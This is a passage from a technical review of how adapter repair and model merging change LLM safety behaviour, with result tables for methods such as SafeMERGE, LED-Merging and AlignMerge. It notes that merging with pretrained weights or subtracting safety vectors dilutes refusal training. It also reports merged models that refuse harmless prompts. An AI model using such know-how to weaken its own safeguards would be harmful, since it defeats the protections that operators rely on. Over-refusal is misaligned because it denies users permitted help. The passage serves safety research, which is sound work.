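This suits a library because one safety adapter can repair every task adapter on the same base, and the calculation runs on a CPU. *SafeMERGE* used at most 2,500 examples to train each safety adapter. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) found that a LoRA adapter trained only on malicious requests and safe responses greatly improved safety with little effect on general performance. The repaired adapter may be larger to serve than the original, because a blend of two rank-8 updates can have rank 16.

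Djuhera and colleagues compared all four repairs on four Llama and Qwen models, each trained separately on GSM8K and on biomedical questions. The table averages their eight results for each method. DirectHarm and HexPhi are sets of harmful prompts, and the numbers are percentages of unsafe responses.

| Version | Task accuracy | DirectHarm | HexPhi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60.7 | 12.2 | 8.7 |
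| Ordinary LoRA adapter | 70.3 | 23.2 | 14.3 |
| Safety data mixed into training | 70.3 | 12.0 | 8.2 |
| Safe LoRA | 71.0 | 16.4 | 10.8 |
| RESTA | 62.4 | 13.4 | 10.6 |
| SafeMERGE | 71.0 | 8.9 | 6.9 |

Mixing in safety data restored the original level of safety with no average loss of accuracy. SafeMERGE made the models safer than they had been before training, but its developers ran this comparison themselves. Their plots for choosing τ and α also use GSM8K and DirectHarm, which are in the final comparison, so the method may do worse on new tasks and prompts.

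When Djuhera and colleagues tested RESTA, it removed about 80% of the accuracy that training had added, far more than the 20% in its developers' tests. They couldn't get the original harmful dataset and built the safety vector from other data, so their version may not perform as well as the method can. Their result still shows that the loss of accuracy can depend heavily on how the developer builds the vector.

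The table doesn't show whether the repaired models refuse too much. DirectHarm and HexPhi contain only harmful prompts, so a model that refused more requests of every kind would score better on both. General knowledge and instruction-following scores barely changed, which rules out widespread refusal but not the refusal of harmless questions that sound dangerous. XSTest has 250 safe prompts written to detect this, but Vishnubhotla and colleagues used only its unsafe ones. An operator could run the safe prompts before and after a repair to check whether the model refuses more of them.

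## What happens to safety behaviour when models or adapters are merged?

Merging can weaken a model's safety behaviour, leave it largely intact, or make the model refuse harmless requests along with harmful ones. The outcome depends mostly on whether the merged models all started from the same safety-trained weights, and on how large each model's update is. Some methods preserve refusals during a merge, but one of the best documented loses much of the mathematical ability that fine-tuning had added. Tests of the separate models don't show how the merged model will behave.

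### How a merge changes refusals

Instruction tuning teaches a model, among other things, to refuse harmful requests. Subtracting the pretrained weights from the instruction-tuned weights gives a task vector, τ_chat, which a merge can scale down like any other.

Whether it does depends on the starting point. If developers trained every adapter on the instruction-tuned model, the merged weights are

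θ = θ_chat + λ(τ₁ + … + τₙ)

and the refusal training stays at full strength inside θ_chat. But if the instruction-tuned model is only one member of a group with a common pretrained ancestor, the merged weights are

θ = θ_pre + λ(τ_chat + τ₁ + … + τₙ)

and a plain average of four members keeps only a quarter of τ_chat. Song and Zheng note that subtracting the safety task vector from a safety-tuned model can recover an unaligned one. Averaging an instruction-tuned model with models that lack its safety training goes part of the way in the same direction.

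Adapter libraries usually start from an instruction-tuned model, so for them the bigger risk is overwriting the safety behaviour that model already has. A task's update may change the weights that refusals depend on, and in a TIES merge a few large task updates can outweigh the update from a safety adapter. If one of the merged models or adapters already answers harmful requests, the merged model can also end up doing so.

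Merging can also make a model refuse too much. If one of the merged models or adapters had heavy refusal training, its update may be large enough to make the merged model refuse many kinds of requests. *Towards Comprehensive Post Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Safety Patching* (2024) found that the merging methods of the time did not resolve the conflict between refusing enough and refusing too much.

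Nearly all the evidence comes from merging whole models. The closest test with LoRA adapters is of SafeMERGE, the repair method from the previous section that blends in a safety adapter.

### Diluted safety training

A small share of pretrained weights can be enough to lower a safety score sharply. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, mixed instruction-tuned models with their own pretrained versions:

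θ = (1 − λ)θ_pre + λθ_chat

They did this to make the models less overconfident. Instruction tuning had raised the models' average confidence on a set of hard science questions from about 40% to over 90% without a matching rise in accuracy. Expected calibration error measures the gap between confidence and accuracy, so a lower value is better.

The table shows their results for Gemma 3 12B. MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning, and IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions. A higher ToxiGen score means less toxicity, while a higher WMDP score means more knowledge of hazardous subjects. All figures except the calibration error are percentages.

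| λ | MMLU-Pro accuracy | Calibration error on MMLU-Pro | IFEval | ToxiGen | WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pretrained) | 42.4 | 0.02 | 19.4 | 43.2 | 56.2 |
| 0.5 | 44.1 | 0.27 | 47.5 | 43.3 | 58.8 |
| 0.7 | 43.2 | 0.35 | 55.5 | 54.6 | 58.5 |
| 0.9 | 41.4 | 0.43 | 76.2 | 58.2 | 58.3 |
| 1 (instruction-tuned) | 39.8 | 0.53 | 77.1 | 86.4 | 56.4 |

The merge with λ = 0.9 is more accurate and less overconfident than the instruction-tuned model, and it follows instructions almost as well. But its ToxiGen score is 28 points lower, a drop of about two thirds of the gap between the instruction-tuned and pretrained models. Qwen2.5 7B's score fell similarly, from 82.8 to 58.1, when pretrained weights made up a tenth of the mixture.

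The WMDP scores stayed within a few points throughout. This doesn't contradict the ToxiGen results, because WMDP measures a model's hazardous knowledge, not whether it refuses harmful requests. Both parents had roughly the same hazardous knowledge, so a merge of the two should have it as well. A flat WMDP score is therefore no evidence that a merge has preserved refusals.

Hu, Minixhofer and Collier call the pretrained model a "safety floor" and argue that a mixture adds no new risk because anyone can already download the pretrained model. Their figures don't quite support the claim that every mixture is at least as safe as the pretrained model. All nine Qwen mixtures had lower ToxiGen scores than pretrained Qwen, by up to 2.5 points, and all nine Gemma mixtures showed slightly more hazardous knowledge than either parent. These differences are small, but the drop in safety is large when the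 mixtures are compared with the instruction-tuned model that customers were using before, which is the more useful comparison for an operator.

The size of that drop is hard to interpret. Gemma's ToxiGen score is 43.2 at the first four settings of λ and 43.3 at the next two. A model that gave the same answer to every question would produce a plateau like this, so the test may have stopped distinguishing between the mixtures.

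### Unsafe members

In *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* (2024), Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues made the first systematic case that merging can undermine safety. They showed that a single misaligned model can compromise a merge whose other members are aligned. In *Alignment-Preserving Large Language Model Merging via Fisher-Guided Geometric Constraints* (2025), Roy, Patel and colleagues describe the damage as more toxic output and more successful jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals), with task scores largely unchanged.

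Hammoud and colleagues' remedy applies to methods that use data to choose each member's weight in the merge. They generate safety examples and add them to that data, so that safe behaviour becomes another skill to optimise. With αₖ as the weight of member k, the search looks for values that give a low loss on both the task examples and the safety examples when the merged model is

θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + … + αₙτₙ

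Adjusting the members' merge weights requires no retraining, but each weight scales everything a member has learned. Reducing the weight of an unsafe coding model therefore also removes some of its coding skill.

In *LED-Merging*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested several merging methods on sets of models that included unsafe ones. One set contained three models built on Llama 3 8B: Meta's instruction-tuned version, a mathematics specialist and a coding specialist. In the table, the HarmBench and SORRY-Bench columns give the percentage of each benchmark's harmful requests that the model answered. The other columns give accuracy on school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH) and short programming problems (MBPP).

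| Model | HarmBench | SORRY-Bench | GSM8K | MATH | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned | 21.5 | 18.7 | 81.1 | 24.6 | 1.0 |
| Mathematics specialist | 42.0 | 50.6 | 79.0 | 36.7 | none |
| Coding specialist | 61.3 | 90.4 | none | none | 33.6 |
| Merged, task arithmetic | 32.0 | 38.4 | 13.1 | 9.9 | 21.8 |
| Merged, TIES | 41.3 | 46.4 | 53.0 | 16.7 | 50.2 |
| Merged, Model Stock | 23.3 | 17.8 | 52.9 | 15.2 | 47.8 |
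| Merged, LED-Merging | 20.8 | 10.4 | 52.4 | 15.1 | 44.6 |

Task arithmetic and TIES produced models that were less safe than the instruction-tuned member but much safer than the coding specialist. A merge can also be less safe than all its members, so the worst member's score is not a safe upper limit for the merge. When Ma and colleagues combined an instruction-tuned Mistral 7B with a mathematics specialist, the two members answered 54.8% and 46.0% of the HarmBench requests, and their TIES merge answered 62.0%.

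### Separating safety weights from task weights

LED-Merging tries to find the weights that matter for safety and keep other tasks from changing them. The name stands for its three steps:

1. **Location.** For each task, it runs example data through both the base model and the fine-tuned one, and scores every weight by multiplying the weight by its gradient. A high score means that a small proportional change to the weight would affect the answers a lot.
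2. **Election.** It keeps the changes only to weights that score highly in both models.
3. **Disjoint merging.** If several tasks elect the same weight, it discards all their changes to that weight. It then scales and adds the changes that remain.

TIES chooses which changes to trim by their size alone. Ma and colleagues argue that size is a poor guide to which weights safety depends on, and that safety and task skills often rely on the same weights. When they compared the most important 20% of weights for each, the overlap was substantial in most layers and greater in the attention matrices than in the feed-forward ones. They did not test adapters, but if this also holds for LoRA, adapters that change only the attention matrices change the weights where conflicts with safety are most likely.

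The abstract of *LED-Merging* reports that the method preserves 95% of task performance and cites its 52.4% on GSM8K as an example. But that is only two thirds of the mathematics specialist's 79.0%, and the instruction-tuned model scored 81.1% before merging. An operator who cared about school mathematics would have done better to use that model unmerged. The merged model did much better on coding, where it beat the coding specialist on MBPP.

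Most of the loss in mathematical ability shown in the table comes from merging in general, because TIES and Model Stock scored about the same as LED-Merging on GSM8K. In the Mistral merge, however, LED-Merging itself caused the loss. The figures are percentages.

| Mistral 7B model | HarmBench | SORRY-Bench | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned | 54.8 | 53.1 | 50.2 | 9.7 |
| Mathematics specialist | 46.0 | 69.6 | 75.4 | 27.3 |
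| LED-Merging without the disjoint step | 63.0 | 85.3 | 72.9 | 23.2 |
| LED-Merging | 16.0 | 24.2 | 50.3 | 14.2 |

Without the disjoint step, the merged model kept most of the specialist's advantage in mathematics but answered more harmful requests than either of the models merged. With the step, it was far safer than both but lost almost all of the specialist's advantage on GSM8K and three quarters of it on MATH, plausibly because the step discards every change that two tasks compete for. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on what the merged model is for, but the disjoint step is not a good way to keep both safety and mathematical skill.

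Model Stock deserves more attention than it gets in the paper. On the three Llama models, it was almost as safe as LED-Merging and slightly better on all three task tests, without needing gradients or example data. It was much less reliable elsewhere. When it merged three models built on Llama 2 13B, the result could no longer follow ordinary instructions and solved only 6% of the programming problems.

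Ma and colleagues left out the safety scores of that merge and similar ones because a model that can't answer anything will also fail to answer harmful requests. As with the incoherent adapter in the previous section, a safety score means little until the developer has checked that the model's ordinary answers make sense.

### Refusals that crowd out other skills

In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) found that a merged model kept its refusals but lost its ability to grade how harmful prompts were. They fully fine-tuned two copies of Gemma 3 1B, then merged them with equal weights. One copy learned from the CARES dataset to grade the harmfulness of medical prompts from 0 to 3. The other learned from WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised attacks and harmless prompts, to refuse the attacks.

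| Model | Correct harm grades (%) | Attacks refused (%) | Harmless prompts answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma 3 1B | 0.3 | 28.7 | 92.9 |
| Harm-grading specialist | 77.0 | 0.8 | 100.0 |
| Refusal specialist | 0.8 | 88.0 | 73.8 |
| Merged, averaging | 12.7 | 81.1 | 81.0 |
| Merged, TIES | 0.6 | 82.2 | 74.3 |
| Merged, DARE-TIES | 0.8 | 85.3 | 72.9 |

The merged models refused over 80% of attacks, even though the harm-grading specialist that went into them refused almost nothing. They also refused between 19% and 27% of harmless prompts, compared with 7% for the original model, and lost most or all of their ability to grade harm.

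The two task vectors were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of 0.011, so fine-tuning had not pushed the two models' weights in opposite directions overall. But the refusal specialist's update was four to five times larger in every layer, probably because that model was trained on 262,000 examples and the other on 9,000. Where the two updates had opposite signs, a TIES merge kept the refusal update's sign 73.5% of the time.

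To test this explanation, Choudhary and colleagues retrained the refusal specialist on 9,000 examples and merged again. The averaged model now gave correct grades 10.5% of the time and refused 58.8% of attacks. The DARE-TIES model gave correct grades 20.0% of the time, refused 29.2% of attacks and answered 92.4% of harmless prompts. A smaller refusal update therefore shifted the balance between grading and refusal under DARE-TIES, but no method produced a model with both skills. Training on the smaller dataset also made the specialist itself refuse fewer attacks (77.0% instead of 88.0%), so it is unclear how much of the shift came from the size of the update.

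A cleaner test would be to train both models on all their data, then scale the two updates to the same size before merging. Choudhary and colleagues recommend this test but have not run it. *Compress then Merge*, described earlier, has a setting that equalises the sizes of adapters' updates, so a similar experiment with LoRA adapters should be fairly easy to run.

The claim in the paper's title, that refusal overwrites recognition, may be stronger than the measurements support. Guessing among four grades would be right about 25% of the time, so scores below 1% suggest that the TIES and DARE-TIES models usually did not reply with a grade at all. The original Gemma, which had not been trained to give grades, also scored low, at 0.3%. The merged models might still have recognised harmful prompts internally while refusing to answer in the required form.

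In either case, an operator who merged a content-moderation or triage adapter with a strongly trained refusal adapter could lose the moderation or triage function. The experiment covers only one small model and one pair of skills, and other merge weights might have kept more of both skills.

### Adding a safety specialist

These results suggest that an operator could preserve safety behaviour in a merged model by including a safety-trained model in the merge. Thakkar et al. (2024), in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors to Achieve Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-Offs in LLMs*, did this for Llama 3 models specialised in medicine and finance. Their method, MergeAlign, combines a specialist model's task vector with an aligned model's. They report substantial improvements in alignment with little or no loss on tests of medical and financial knowledge.

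Song and Zheng (2026) still consider safety in merged medical models an open problem. Besides refusing harmful requests, a medical model has to be factually accurate and express suitable uncertainty, which a refusal test doesn't measure.

For MergeBench, a test of five-way merges, He, Zeng and colleagues trained the safety specialist on WildJailbreak and a similar dataset, WildGuardMix. They counted refusals on three sets of harmful prompts and also measured accuracy on XSTest, where a model loses marks for refusing harmless requests.

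MergeBench's overall averages put a rough limit on how much of this safety score the merges lost. The merges of the instruction-tuned 9B Gemma averaged 99.3% of their specialists' scores over all five domains. If no other domain exceeded 100%, they kept at least 96.5% of the safety specialist's score. For the instruction-tuned 8B Llama, the average was 90.9%, which gives a minimum of only 54.5%. The averages for the small pretrained models are too low to rule out a complete loss. Some merges did beat their specialists, so the true minimums could be lower. The results therefore show that a five-way merge can keep its safety behaviour on a strong base model, but not that it usually will.

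Roy and colleagues merged a safety specialist with task specialists on Llama 3 8B, but merging by plain averaging helped very little. The table gives the percentage of toxic answers and the scores for instruction following and reasoning.

| Model | Toxic answers (%) | Instructions | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned base | 18.4 | 78.2 | 73.5 |
| Safety specialist | 6.1 | 74.6 | 69.2 |
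| First task specialist | 25.8 | 82.4 | 79.1 |
| Second task specialist | 24.1 | 83.1 | 80.3 |
| Merged, averaging | 22.7 | 82.0 | 78.4 |
| Merged, TIES | 17.6 | 81.5 | 78.2 |
| Merged, SafeMERGE | 11.8 | 80.9 | 77.4 |
| Merged, AlignMerge | 8.3 | 82.0 | 79.6 |

In Roy and colleagues' experiment, averaging a safety specialist with task specialists gave a model almost as toxic as the task specialists and more toxic than the base. In Choudhary and colleagues' experiment, averaging preserved most refusals because the refusal update was by far the largest. If Roy and colleagues' safety update was smaller than the task updates, that would explain why averaging nearly erased its effect. The experiments also used different tests, and a model can refuse most direct attacks and still write something toxic in reply to an ordinary prompt.

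### A penalty on safety-relevant changes

AlignMerge, the method that Roy and colleagues propose, makes safety part of the calculation that produces the merged weights. It starts from the instruction-tuned model and looks for a change, δ, that minimises the sum of three terms:

distance from the members' updates + penalty for moving in safety-relevant directions + penalty for falling below a safety target

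The method finds the safety-relevant directions by computing gradients on safety prompts and their responses. It heavily penalises directions in which a small step changes those responses a lot, and does not penalise the rest.

With only the first term, the best δ is the weighted average of the members' updates, so AlignMerge reduces to ordinary averaging. The effect of the second term is easiest to see in a single direction. Let m be the average of the members' updates in that direction, g its importance to the tasks, and f its importance to safety multiplied by the strength of the penalty. The method then minimises g(δ − m)² + fδ², and the answer is

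δ = m × g/(g + f)

If the direction doesn't matter to safety, f is zero and the merge makes the full average change. If f is four times g, the merge makes only a fifth of that change. Lowering λ in task arithmetic would shrink useful and harmful changes by the same proportion. This method avoids that as long as the two lie in different directions, but Ma and colleagues' finding that safety and task skills share many weights suggests that useful and harmful changes will often share a direction.

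The third term uses the Alignment Quality Index (AQI), which measures how clearly a model's internal activations separate safe prompts from unsafe ones. The developer sets a minimum AQI, for example 95% of the starting model's score. The penalty is zero for a merge above the minimum and grows with the square of any shortfall.

In the table, AlignMerge cut toxic answers to 8.3%, not far above the safety specialist's 6.1%. It scored 1.1 points lower than the better task specialist in following instructions and 0.7 lower in reasoning. These losses are much smaller than LED-Merging's, though the two teams used different models and tests. Removing the penalty on directions raised the rate of toxic answers to 14.7%, and removing the safety target raised it to 13.9%, so both safety terms contributed.

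AlignMerge also had the best AQI of all the merges (0.77, compared with 0.59 for averaging), but this is weak evidence because the method optimises AQI directly. The rate of toxic answers is a fairer test. Roy and colleagues also compare AlignMerge with a method they call MergeAlign, which had 10.5% toxic answers. They attribute it to Hammoud and colleagues, but MergeAlign is the name of Thakkar et al.'s method, so it is unclear which of the two methods they ran. An independent test would help settle how much better AlignMerge is.

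A developer needs labelled safety prompts and enough GPU memory to compute gradients. When the adapters come from strangers, these requirements are easier to meet than those of safe retraining, because the prompts concern the base model's behaviour and not the adapters' private data.

### Testing the deployed combination

*When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) reports that whole models that pass safety tests separately can be unsafe once merged, and an operator should assume the same is true of adapters. Each adapter's own safety test records still help the operator decide what to leave out of a merge, but the operator has to test the exact weights that will answer users.

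Gemma's ToxiGen score dropped at λ = 0.9, which shows that changing even one setting requires a new test. Replacing one adapter, switching from averaging to TIES or compressing the merged update could have similar effects.

The choice of tests matters as much as their timing. Testing with harmless requests that sound dangerous would have identified the overcautious merges of Gemma 3 1B, which did very well when tested only with attacks. The operator should also run the same tests on the instruction-tuned base model, because a merge that refuses 85% of attacks could be safer than one base model but much less safe than another.

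Safety scores can also guide the choice of λ and the other merge settings, as in Hammoud and colleagues' remedy. A developer who does this should keep a separate set of prompts for the final check, because after 20 or 30 trial merges, the best one may score well partly because it happens to suit the prompts used to select it.
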